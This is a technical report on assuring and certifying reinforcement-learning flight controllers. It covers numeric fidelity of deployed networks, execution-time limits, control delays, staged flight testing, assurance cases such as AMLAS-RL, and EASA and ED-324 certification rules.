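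Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, distinguish four levels of detail at which engineers can specify a network:

1. The mathematical formula.
2. The number format, including what happens when a result is too large for it. An 8-bit integer, for example, goes no higher than 127.
3. The order of the operations, and the approximations used for functions such as the exponential.
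4. The processor instructions that carry out each operation.

Two versions that match at all four levels give identical outputs. The popular exchange format ONNX covers only the mathematical formula, and Valot and colleagues found some of its definitions incomplete. They also had to adjust every exported network before a code generator would accept it. One network type was not supported by either open-source generator in their study, so they rebuilt that network by hand.

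Matching all four levels can be expensive, so they propose a budget for the difference. Let $\hat f_1$ be the trained network, $\hat f_2$ the installed one and $\varepsilon$ the largest difference between their outputs. For the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance from the right answer, the relation is simple:

$$\text{MAE}(\hat f_2) \le \text{MAE}(\hat f_1) + \varepsilon$$

One network estimates an aircraft's weight. Its error was 0.053 against a limit of 0.07, leaving a margin of 0.017. Under the strictest of the eight measures, the margin was only 0.008. Tests on 4,288 samples then compared several number formats with the original.

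| Number format | Largest output difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | 0.0000006 | Yes |
| 32-bit floating point, on an avionics processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| bfloat16, a shortened 32-bit format | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

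Only the 32-bit version in the table ran on the avionics processor, and the rest ran on an Intel server. The budget for a second network, which estimates loads on an aircraft, was 0.015. The published results list bfloat16 and 14-bit integers as failures, although their printed difference of 0.01 is within that budget. The figures may have lost digits in rounding.

The differences are the largest found in the test samples and could be larger outside those samples. Valot and colleagues leave a proof of the limit to future research.

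A shift of 0.0000007 hardly matters to a weight estimate, but it can matter to a controller that chooses from a fixed set of commands. If the descent network gives two angles almost equal top scores, a rounding difference can change which one it commands. Rounding can raise or lower each score by up to $\varepsilon$, so the choice is certain to stay the same only if the gap between the best two scores exceeds $2\varepsilon$. Developers can log how often the gap is smaller than this. They should also repeat whole descents with the installed version, since one changed command alters every later observation.

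### A helicopter weight estimator on two processors

Identical outputs avoid this problem and are sometimes achievable. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) converted a network that estimates a helicopter's weight during takeoff, since helicopters have no onboard sensor for it. The network learned from recorded flights, not by reinforcement learning, but a reinforcement-learning controller would go through the same conversion. The network reads 14 flight parameters at 25 moments, half a second apart. The converted version had to finish within 1 ms and give exactly the same output as the trained network.

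The team first changed the network to suit the hardware. The original design used exponential functions, which are slow to compute, and had no upper limit on some intermediate values. The new design clamps these values between 0 and 1. This makes overflow easier to rule out but changes the outputs, so the network may need further training to regain its accuracy. A controller changed in this way would need to go through the perturbation tests again.

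Nine versions of a trained network were built for two avionics processors, running at 900 MHz and 300 MHz, with different compilers, number formats and settings. Eight versions matched the original network exactly on the test data. The ninth did not match because its compiler used a fused multiply-add, an instruction that calculates $xy + z$ and rounds once instead of twice. A strict compiler setting disabled the instruction and restored the match. The network and its source code were the same before and after this change, so a test report should record the compiler settings as well as the weights.

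Four of the eight matching versions use 16-bit integers. The 2025 comparison found that this format shifts a similar network's outputs by up to 0.0004, so these four presumably match a trained network that had already been rounded to 16 bits. Engineers would still have to check the effects of the rounding separately.

The fastest version used 16-bit integers on the 900 MHz processor. Valot and colleagues concluded that speed was not a concern for this network, and that 32-bit numbers are the best compromise if the weights fit in the processor's cache, its small fast memory. They measured ordinary running time and left the worst case to a full certification project, which would have to allow for cache delays and for other programs competing for the same hardware.

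### Calculating the worst-case execution time

Even after a thousand timed runs of a program, the next run may be slower than all of them, for example because another program has just emptied the cache. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) points out that people often confuse real-time execution with fast execution. A controller that always takes 15 ms suits a 20 ms deadline better than one that usually takes 1 ms but occasionally takes 30 ms.

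Static analysis calculates a limit without running the program. A tool divides the compiled code into blocks without branches and uses a model of the processor to work out the most cycles each block can take. It then finds the most expensive path through the program:

$$\text{WCET} \le \max_{\text{paths}} \sum_b n_b\, c_b$$

Here $c_b$ is the limit for block $b$ in processor cycles and $n_b$ is the number of times the path runs it. For many programs, bounding $n_b$ is the hard part, because it depends on the data. It is much easier for a feed-forward neural network, whose loops always run the same number of times. Retraining changes the weights but not the loops, so the timing analysis can often be reused, although the behavioural tests cannot.

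If the descent controller's network had four inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and 11 outputs, it would need 4 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 11 = 5,056 multiplications. If each multiplication took at most 20 cycles and each of the 128 hidden neurons added 100 more, the total would be about 114,000 cycles, or 1.1 ms at 100 MHz. This supports the claim by Raz and colleagues that the trained network needs "minimal computational resources", but they report no timing test, and the one-second interval must also cover reading the sensors, estimating the state and sending the command.

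Tools can generate code that suits this kind of analysis. *ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that turns a trained feed-forward network into C code with the same behaviour. The OTAWA analysis tool can then calculate the code's worst-case execution time. Earlier slides by De Albuquerque Silva, *Automatic predictable C code generation of machine learning models for avionics systems*, give results for six networks, including two for the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system. The table converts four of the execution-time limits to seconds, assuming a 100 MHz clock for illustration.

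| Network | Largest output difference | Limit in cycles | Time at 100 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, "regular50" version | 0 | 29 million | 0.29 s |
| ACAS Xu, "decreasing128" version | 0.0046 | 137 million | 1.4 s |
| Ten-layer network, 32-bit numbers | 0.00000006 | 270 million | 2.7 s |
| 16 hidden layers, 64-bit numbers | 0 | 109 billion | 18 minutes |

At this clock speed, only one of the two ACAS Xu networks would meet the descent vehicle's one-second interval. Neither would be fast enough to control a drone that needs 100 commands a second. Designers therefore need a timing limit before they choose a network's size, because shrinking the network later means retraining it.

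### Several cores and special hardware

Splitting a neural network between processor cores can make it run faster, but it also makes the worst-case execution time harder to calculate. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) adds this kind of splitting to ACETONE. A scheduler decides before the flight which core runs each layer. A core that needs another core's result waits until a flag in shared memory shows that the data are ready.

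In a test on an image network based on GoogLeNet, spreading the work over four cores lowered the calculated limit on running time from 29.0 to 26.8 billion cycles. The reduction was only 8% because two layers that could not run in parallel accounted for 83% of the original total. In the part of the network with parallel branches, the limit fell by 46%.

On a real four-core processor, the overall gain was again 8%, but the parallel part gained only 31% because cores sometimes had to wait before writing new data. In one of ten measurements, a layer that normally took about 500,000 cycles took far longer. The cores also interfered with each other when they loaded the input at the same time. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues add a margin to every limit instead of calculating such interference.

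OTAWA has no model of the processor the researchers used, so they calculated the limits for a different one. We therefore can't check whether the margin would have covered the slow run. The calculation gives a fair idea of how much parallel code helps, but a certifier would need a limit for the processor used in flight.

Special hardware for neural networks is faster still, but its compilers can make the compiled network difficult to trace back to the original. Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025), in *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, addressed this problem for an accelerator that stores inputs and weights as 8-bit integers and adds up the products in 32 bits. Its original compiler transforms the network many times, so they wrote a simpler one that saves the output of every stage for inspection. They used it to run a small image network on simulators of the accelerator.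 Most of the controllers in this report are small enough for an ordinary processor, but an accelerator becomes attractive when the policy also has to interpret camera images.

### Delay in reinforcement learning

A computation that always meets its deadline still takes time, and the vehicle keeps moving while it runs. Standard reinforcement learning ignores this. The simulator stops, the policy picks an action from the current state, and the simulator applies that action as if no time had passed:

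$$a_t = \pi(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ramstedt and Pal let the state change while the policy is deciding. If the computation takes one full step, the vehicle carries out the previous command in the meantime:

$$a_t = \pi(s_t, a_{t-1}), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_{t-1})$$

The policy now receives the pending command $a_{t-1}$ along with the state, because it needs both to predict where the vehicle will be when the new command takes effect. If the delay lasts several steps, it needs all the pending commands. Ramstedt and Pal designed a training algorithm around this formulation, and it outperformed the widely used SAC algorithm in simulated control tasks.

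A policy that ignores a pending command can overcorrect. For example, a drone is 1 m too high, and its policy always corrects the whole error it measures. Without delay, one step removes the error. With a delay of one step, the drone is still 1 m too high at the next measurement, so the policy issues a second 1 m correction. The first correction brings the drone to the right height, and the second pushes it 1 m too low. The error cycles through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1 and 0 m indefinitely. A policy that accounts for the pending correction issues no second one, and the drone stops at the right height.

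At its starting speed, the descent vehicle travels 150 m during a 50 ms delay. This movement is mostly horizontal at first, because the vehicle starts in level flight. It descends 27 km in 35.5 seconds, an average of about 760 m per second, or roughly 38 m every 50 ms. That is small compared with the 1.5 km variation in starting altitude that the controller tolerated.

But the delay would recur with every command, including the final ones that level the vehicle out, and none of the six test cases by Raz and colleagues includes a delay. It would be easy to add one to the simulation by keeping the previous angle for the first 50 ms of every second, then for 100 ms, 200 ms and so on until descents begin to fail. Engineers could then set a time limit for the whole chain from sensor to control surface.

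A constant delay is easier to handle than one that varies, because the policy can learn to anticipate it. Developers can make the delay constant by holding every command until a fixed moment, even if the computation finishes early. That moment has to come after the worst-case execution time, so an overly cautious estimate of that time makes every command later than necessary. If the delay can't be made constant, developers can vary it during training over the range measured on the real hardware.

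### From simulation to restricted flight

Engineers usually replace the simulated parts of a system with real ones in stages. The names of the stages vary between companies, but the order is much the same.

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nothing | Weaknesses of the policy in the modelled conditions |
| Software-in-the-loop | The flight code, on an ordinary computer | Conversion errors, wrong units, wrong scaling |
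| Processor-in-the-loop | The flight code on the flight computer | Compiler effects, lack of memory, missed deadlines |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The flight computer with its real connections, and often real sensors or actuators | Wrong message rates, delays, slow actuators, faulty handovers |
| Restricted flight | The whole vehicle, within tight limits | Errors in the aerodynamic model, vibration, real sensor noise |

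Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real flight computer to a simulator that runs in real time. The simulator calculates the vehicle's motion and sends the computer the signals that its sensors would produce. The computer sends back commands as it would in flight. If a command is late, the simulated vehicle keeps moving, whereas an ordinary training simulation would pause until the command arrived. Engineers can also disconnect a sensor or jam an actuator without endangering anyone.

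A bench test with the fixed-wing interceptor's real telemetry link would probably have shown before takeoff that observations arrived less often than in training. It could not have shown whether the aircraft turns as sharply as the simulator predicts, because the bench simulates the aircraft's motion with the same kind of model.

Restricting test flights limits the harm from such errors. For example, the fixed-wing interceptor and the quadcopter both chased virtual targets, so they could not collide with them. But each restriction also removes a source of failure, so testers have to lift them one by one to find any failures the restrictions had prevented.

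The descent vehicle would be difficult to test in this way. A slow flight in dense air poses a different control problem from a descent that begins at 30 km and 3 km/s, so trials could not start with a gentler version of the manoeuvre. More of the evidence would have to come from the earlier stages of testing and from comparing the aerodynamic model with flights of similar vehicles.

### Controlling a fusion plasma

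One of the fastest learned controllers tested on real equipment controlled the TCV tokamak in Lausanne, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes the policy, which sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second, leaving 0.1 ms for each cycle.

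To meet this deadline, the researchers kept the network that picks the actions small. The training method uses a second network to estimate how good those actions are, and they made it larger because it doesn't have to run on the machine. They also included sensor noise and delays in the simulator.

The researchers trained the policy entirely in simulation and then ran it on the tokamak without further adjustment. It held the plasma in several shapes and, in one experiment, kept two separate plasmas in the machine at once. A conventional controller started each experiment and handed control to the policy at a set time. During training, the researchers steered the policy away from conditions where they did not trust the simulator's physics. This precaution is sensible if the machine can also avoid those conditions, but an aircraft in an emergency may not be able to.

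### Racing against human pilots

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues raced a drone called Swift against three human champions on an indoor track with seven gates. The pilots had a week to practise. Swift flew with its own camera, motion sensor and computer, and its policy commanded total thrust and turning rates. It won 15 of 25 races, and its best time was about half a second faster than the best human time.

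Simulation alone was not accurate enough at these speeds. The researchers flew the drone, compared its real motion and position estimates with the simulator's, and built models of the differences. They added these models to the simulator and trained the policy further. The method works well if the recorded flights resemble the later ones. A damaged propeller or different lighting could produce errors that the models don't cover.

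Eight of Swift's ten losses came from collisions, four with a gate and four with its opponent. Collisions therefore ended 32% of its races, on a track it had trained for. Swift won more often than a human champion, but racing rewards risks that would be unacceptable in a vehicle with passengers. The human pilots could sometimes continue after a crash, which Swift had not learned to do.

In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a tournament in Abu Dhabi. It used a single camera, and its neural network commanded the motors directly at speeds of up to about 96 km/h. Direct motor control is therefore no longer limited to slow flight, although a race does not measure safety.

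### Learned agents in a fighter aircraft

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022, under a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, it began flying with machine-learning agents, some of them trained by reinforcement learning. The early flights used simulated opponents and simulated weapons. DARPA reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations, which it said were to be expected. It did not publish enough detail to show whether the differences came from the aerodynamic model, the sensors or delays.

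In September 2023, the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and at one point came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could switch the agent off at any time, but DARPA says they never had to during the dogfights. DARPA did not announce who won.

The trial showed that a learned agent can fly a full-size fighter close to another aircraft under supervision. The safety pilots' record is encouraging, but they were on board because nobody had certified the agents to fly without them. An uncrewed aircraft would need an automatic safety filter to do the safety pilots' job.

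### Why a few successful flights do not bound a failure rate

The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. By the earlier calculation for tests without failures, 21 independent flights without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 13% per flight. That limit does not apply here, because the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the same period, and each version flew only a few times.

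Test flights also differ from routine operation in ways that make failures less likely. Teams choose the weather, keep the vehicle within cautious limits and stop when something looks wrong. If a safety pilot takes over just before an accident, the flight ends safely even though the controller may have failed. Testers should count such interventions as controller failures, or at least report them separately.

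Real flights are a good way to check a simulator. A single flight yields thousands of measurements of position, speed and actuator movement, which engineers can compare with the simulator's predictions for the same commands. If the real vehicle consistently turns 10% more slowly than predicted, engineers will see this within a handful of flights. Developers can then correct the model and repeat the simulated tests that depended on it. If the predictions match the measurements, the simulated tests are more credible, but only for the speeds, weather and manoeuvres that the flights included.

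## Assurance arguments, certification rules and a full test programme

Running all the tests described so far would give the developers of the descent vehicle a tolerance for angle errors, results from thousands of simulated descents, perhaps a proof about the network, a limit on its running time and some measurements from real flights. Each result rests on different assumptions, and an authority still has to decide whether together they justify carrying passengers. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It shows how the results support that claim and which assumptions nobody has checked.

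### The structure of an assurance case

The argument starts from one claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. For the descent vehicle, the main claim might be that the controller safely completes at least 999 of every 1,000 emergency descents. It depends on four smaller claims:

1. The definition of a safe descent covers every hazard.
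2. The installed controller meets that definition in at least 999 of 1,000 simulated descents.
3. The simulation represents the real vehicle and the emergencies it will face.
4. The sensors, actuators and flight computer stay within the limits that the tests assumed.

About 3,000 simulated descents without a failure would support the claim about simulated descents. A million more would not help show that the simulation is realistic, which requires measurements from real hardware. Writing the argument down makes it harder to use extra evidence for one claim to hide a lack of evidence for another.

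Doubts about the smaller claims also add up. If reviewers are 95% confident in each of the four, and no two can be false at once, the chance that all four hold is 80%. Reviewers therefore gain most by looking for the claim with the weakest support.

### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

AMLAS is a method for building assurance cases for supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known right answers. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt it to reinforcement learning. Their version, AMLAS-RL, has six stages:

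1. Safety scoping: the team describes the vehicle and its surroundings, and decides which safety requirements the learned controller has to meet.
2. Safety requirements: the team translates these into requirements that engineers can train and test against.
3. Data management: the team writes a training plan, a plan for the developers' own tests and a plan for independent verification.
4. Model learning: the developers design the reward, train one or more candidates and pick the best.
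5. Model verification: a separate team tests the chosen controller according to its own plan.
6. Model deployment: engineers integrate the controller into the system, test it in realistic operations and log its failures.

Each stage produces part of the assurance argument and the evidence for it. If a requirement does not hold, the team returns to an earlier stage and keeps what it has learned.

Two of the stages differ considerably from the original method. In supervised learning, engineers can translate a system requirement into an acceptable error rate, such as the share of objects a detector may miss. A reinforcement-learning controller has no list of right answers, and a command that looks odd by itself may be part of a good manoeuvre. Imrie and colleagues therefore set requirements on whole sequences of actions. These requirements are much the same as the vehicle's if the controller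 has full control of it, but overlap less if the controller only steers.

The original data-management stage produces datasets. In reinforcement learning, the controller generates its own experience instead, so AMLAS-RL applies the quality criteria for datasets to the simulator and the training plan. The simulated inputs must resemble those of the deployed system, the simulated motion must match the real dynamics, and the simulator must cover the whole operating envelope. The training plan must make the controller visit a balanced range of situations.

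The team has to do all this before training. An earlier safety case for a learned controller on a small self-driving platform, the Quanser QCar, applied three stages of AMLAS to an existing component. Imrie and colleagues prefer to settle the requirements first, so that developers don't train a controller and then discover that they trained it for the wrong thing.

### The delivery vehicle

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle, the same one whose 602 successes in 1,000 trials were too few to show a 60% success rate. The vehicle must drive to a goal in an area with one obstacle and eight unsafe zones that could damage its cargo. Its controller receives 48 range readings and sets the speed of each wheel. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per step, so it must arrive within 250 steps.

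The scoping stage produced three requirements. The vehicle must have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching the goal before its energy runs out. It must not spend more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, a limit that came from a hazard study. It must not hit the obstacle in more than 10% of missions.

The developers ran 1,000 trials with random positions and judged that the controller met the requirements. The verification team then ran 500 random trials and another 250 in which the vehicle started between 0.2 and 0.3 m from the obstacle. The team also used 5,000 trials to build a simplified probability model.

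| Measure | Requirement | Developers' trials | Random verification trials | Trials near the obstacle | Probability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Mean steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 in a mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions that ended in a collision | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

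Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle cannot meet the goal and unsafe-zone requirements when it starts near the obstacle, and they recommend returning to the data-management stage. This is the right decision, although one part of it has stronger evidence than the other.

The lower success rate is only weak evidence that the vehicle fails the requirement. The vehicle reached the goal in 144 of the 250 trials near the obstacle, and a vehicle with a true success rate of 60% would do this badly about a quarter of the time. It is also unclear whether the requirement applies to these trials separately. If 0.6 is an average over all missions, a vehicle could have a lower success rate in a rare situation and still meet the requirement. The requirement should list the kinds of start it covers if it applies to each one.

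The time in unsafe zones is more telling. A mean of 23.48 steps proves that at least one mission exceeded 20, so the vehicle broke the limit. The reverse does not hold, because a mean below 20 cannot show that every mission stayed within the limit. If 80% of missions spent 5 steps in unsafe zones and the other 20% spent 57.5 on average, the mean would be 15.5. One mission in five would then exceed the limit by a wide margin. A mean of 15.51 steps guarantees only that no more than about 74% of missions went over 20:

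$$P(T \ge 21) \le \frac{15.51}{21} \approx 0.74$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps a mission spends in unsafe zones. Collisions also distort the mean of $T$, because a vehicle that crashes early has little time to enter an unsafe zone. The verifiers should instead count the missions in which $T$ exceeds 20. They would also need a maximum permitted share of such missions, since the requirement as written allows none.

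The reward function had no term for this limit either. It subtracted 0.1 points for every step in an unsafe zone, so the 21st step received the same penalty as the first.

### Three results from one simulator

The probability model agrees closely with the random trials, but it adds less evidence than an independent test would, because such a model largely reproduces the success rate of the trials used to build it. The verifiers built a Markov chain, a list of simplified states with the probability of moving from each to the next. They estimated those probabilities from 5,000 simulated trials, then used the PRISM model checker to calculate the chance of reaching the goal.

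The simplified state consists of the mission stage, the remaining energy and the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones. It omits the distance to the goal while the vehicle is travelling, so a vehicle about to arrive and one on the far side of the area can have the same simplified state. The model may still help engineers see where failures begin, a use that Imrie and colleagues mention.

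The developers and verifiers also shared the simulator, which Imrie and colleagues say captures the vehicle's dynamics perfectly. That is reasonable for a vehicle that exists only in simulation, but with a real vehicle, an error in the simulator would affect every column of the table in the same way. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot.

Errors can also enter when engineers turn requirements into formulas. The intended properties are:

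$$P(\text{goal reached before energy runs out}) \ge 0.6, \qquad P(\text{collision}) \le 0.1$$

The published formulas swap the labels for the two outcomes. Taken literally, they would require the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions. The published reward formula also subtracts a penalty that is already negative, which would reward collisions. The results suggest the software used the intended versions. The developers' collision rate of 7.56% is also puzzling, because it would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 trials. An assurance case should include the raw counts and the exact formulas the software used, so that a reviewer can find slips like these.

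### What developers and testers should know

In AMLAS-RL, the developers cannot see the verification plan while they build the controller. If they could, they might train it on the planned test situations, and passing would show only that it had been trained on them. In the delivery example, the developers' random trials revealed no problem, but the verifiers found one by starting the vehicle near the obstacle.

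The separation weakens after the first failed test, because the developers then know that starts near the obstacle cause failures. They should use this in training, but the verifiers will need new situations for the next round. The verifiers could tell the developers what kind of failure occurred and keep the exact test cases to themselves.

It is harder to decide whether testers should know how the developers trained the controller. One argument against it is that safety depends on behaviour, which testers can observe from outside. Lee and colleagues, for example, found near collisions when testing aircraft software that they had only as a compiled program. Testers who study the developers' reasoning may also adopt their blind spots, and suppliers often want to protect their methods.

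EASA (2026) says in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that the behaviour of a machine-learning model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". It suggests that authorities ask how developers selected the data and whether the data represent the intended use. It also suggests they ask what documents, audit access and test evidence they need, what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment. The paper leaves the answers to each authority.

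The case for giving testers access to training information is stronger, because it makes testing more efficient. A tester who knows the range of starting altitudes used to train the descent controller can concentrate on the edges of that range. A tester who sees the reward function will notice that it doesn't include the load on passengers. Testers without access can still find failures in both areas, but they have to guess where to look. Knowing how a controller was trained cannot replace testing its behaviour, because a sensible training plan can still produce a bad policy.

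For the descent controller, testers would need at least the exact weights, the reward function, the range of training conditions and the simulator version. They would also need to know how many candidates the developers rejected, to judge how much of the chosen controller's score was due to luck.

### European rules for reinforcement learning

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The specifications respond to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without known right answers, and EASA will add reinforcement learning later. A second proposal would apply this general framework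 to the rules for each area of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards such requirements.

The other proposal is Issue 03 of EASA's Concept Paper on AI, which was published on 3 June 2026 and closed for comments on 12 August. EASA (2026) says it extends the technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge. The Concept Paper is guidance, not law, so even a final version would not by itself create a way to certify a learned controller.

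EASA classifies AI by its relationship with the human user. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI can act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time. NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2, and Proposed Issue 03 adds Level 3.

Level 3 would describe the descent controller more accurately than Level 2, which could apply if a pilot can override it. A wrong angle held for five seconds late in the descent can cause failure, so a pilot would have to notice the error, understand it and take over within a few seconds. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations.

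### A second V for training

EASA deals with the traceability problem partly by changing the development process. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes a W-shaped process made of two Vs. The first V covers the data, scenarios and knowledge that shape the model, and the second covers the model's implementation.

For the descent controller, the first V would include the choice of starting conditions, the simulator, the reward and the tests of the trained network. The second would include conversion to flight code and tests on the flight computer. This separation is useful because converting a good network to code can introduce errors, as the compiler problem with the helicopter weight estimator showed.

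According to the same summary, EASA treats the operating envelope as a substitute for traceability. Reviewers cannot trace a command to a rule, but they can check that the system was inside the conditions its developers declared it could handle. This works only if the tests justify the declared conditions and leave no gaps like the one in the puck-sliding robot arm's envelope.

According to the same summary, EASA proposes to lower the required assurance by one level for a system that makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. This probably rules out the descent controller, even though it is an emergency system that operates only when passengers are already in danger.

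EASA has also funded work on the methods such a process needs. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes its Machine Learning Application Approval project as a two-year study by Airbus Protect and two partners. The project looked for concrete ways to comply with EASA's guidance, including how to check that data are complete and representative, that a model copes with new inputs and that it is robust. For a reinforcement-learning controller, engineers would have to apply these checks to simulated situations instead of stored examples.

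### The industry standard ED-324/ARP6983

EUROCAE and the standards body SAE International have worked since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE (2026) calls it the first international standard on best practices for developing and certifying aviation products that contain AI.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, describes a draft standard that excludes the descent controller for two reasons. The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning that takes place before use; reinforcement learning will have to wait for a second issue, according to the slides. The first issue also stops at assurance level C, the middle of the five levels, or its equivalent in air traffic management, so engineers cannot use it if their assessment of a failure's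 possible effects requires a higher level.

The draft's definition of a machine-learning constituent would help with controllers. It covers one or more models together with the data processing they need, and the draft treats these as a single unit for assurance. For the descent vehicle, the unit would include the software that scales altitude and speed for the network. Developers could not then rely on the network passing its own tests if an error in that software gave it the wrong inputs.

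The slides describe safety in machine learning as performance at set thresholds and acceptance of errors, which would need more work to apply to a controller. This description suits a network that recognises runway signs, because testers can count its mistakes. A controller's mistakes are harder to count, because the same error may be harmless early in a descent and fatal near the end.

The standard's publication date has slipped. An earlier version of the responsible working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gave a target of 31 December 2025. By August 2025 the target was June 2026, after a first ballot brought in about 1,800 comments. The current version lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, along with a separate report on reinforcement learning that will identify gaps in the standard and is due on 30 June 2027.

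| Document | Status | Learning methods | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised | Levels 1 and 2 |
| Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Proposed in June 2026, comments closed | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Adds Level 3, not binding |
| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Draft, due December 2026 | Supervised, trained before use | Up to assurance level C |
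| Gap analysis for ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due June 2027 | Reinforcement learning | Report, not a standard |

In the meantime, a developer who wants to certify a learned controller has to use the existing rules. The developer can propose an alternative to DO-178C, or the FAA can set special conditions, but neither option establishes in advance what evidence will be enough. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes great potential for machine learning in autonomous flight control, but also uncertainty about how to certify it with confidence.

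### Retesting after a change

An assurance case applies to one version of a system. A change can invalidate part of the evidence, and engineers need to know which part, because repeating every test is safe but often unnecessary. The table applies results from earlier sections to five changes in the descent vehicle.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that may still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with the same network structure | Descents, error tolerances, proofs, comparison of trained and installed outputs | Hazard analysis, worst-case execution time |
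| New processor or compiler settings | Timing and comparison of outputs | Tests of the trained network, if its commands stay identical and on time |
| New altimeter or actuator | Error limits, delays, tests of the whole loop | Proofs about the network alone |
| Wider range of cruise conditions | Tests and proofs for the added conditions, estimated failure rate | Results for specific conditions inside the old range |
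| Correction to the simulator | Every result that depends on the corrected part | Timing and measurements of real hardware |

Repeating all 3,000 simulated descents, at 35.5 seconds each, would take about 30 hours on one computer running in real time. Even a hardware-in-the-loop bench could finish them within a few days. Developers of this vehicle would therefore have little reason to argue that a small change to the weights needs only limited testing.

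Repeated attempts create a statistical problem, however. A controller that fails in exactly one descent in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. If the developers submit ten such controllers one after another, the chance that at least one passes by luck is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The verification team should therefore count every submission, including failures. If it plans for up to ten submissions, it can keep the total chance of a lucky pass below 5% by requiring about 5,300 clean descents for each. It should also draw new random conditions for each one, because developers may otherwise adjust the controller to the old conditions.

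### Monitoring in service

In its September paper, EASA asks how an operator will detect declining performance, changes in the data, cyber threats, incidents and unexpected behaviour after deployment. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) proposes a method for continuous safety assurance across the life cycle.

The descent controller runs only in emergencies. If an emergency occurs on one flight in a million, a fleet that makes 100,000 flights a year would use it about once a decade. Operators therefore can't compare its behaviour with the test results every day, as they could for a controller in constant use, so they have to monitor the conditions on which the assurance case depends.

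Ordinary flights provide much of this information. The operator can record how far the actual angle of attack differs from the commanded one and check whether the difference stays within ±2°. It can also compare the altimeter with an independent measurement and record how often the vehicle cruises outside the tested range of 28.5 to 31.5 km, where an emergency would begin in untested conditions. If any of these limits no longer holds, part of the argument fails, even if the controller has not changed.

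AMLAS-RL extends its log of failures to include the whole sequence of observations and commands, because the command that caused a failure may come long before it. Engineers would need the same record after a real emergency. Imrie and colleagues also suggest looking for behaviour that earns a high reward but causes problems in use. For example, their delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its cargo.

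### A test programme for the descent controller

The programme starts with two hazards. The vehicle could near 3 km on too steep a path, or the descent could put more load on the passengers or airframe than they can bear. Raz and colleagues tested only for the first. The other rows of the table cover possible causes of either hazard.

| What could go wrong | Requirement | Evidence | Acceptance rule |
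|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle arrives too steeply or not at all | At most one failed descent in 1,000 emergencies | Random descents under realistic emergency conditions | No failure in 3,000 descents, or 5,300 if the team allows ten submissions |
| The load is too high | Peak load stays below a limit set by medical and structural specialists | Peak load recorded in the same descents | Any descent over the limit counts as a failure |
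| The controller dives near the ground | No negative angle of attack below 5 km | Proof about the network | The proof covers every observation in the stated region, with a margin for rounding |
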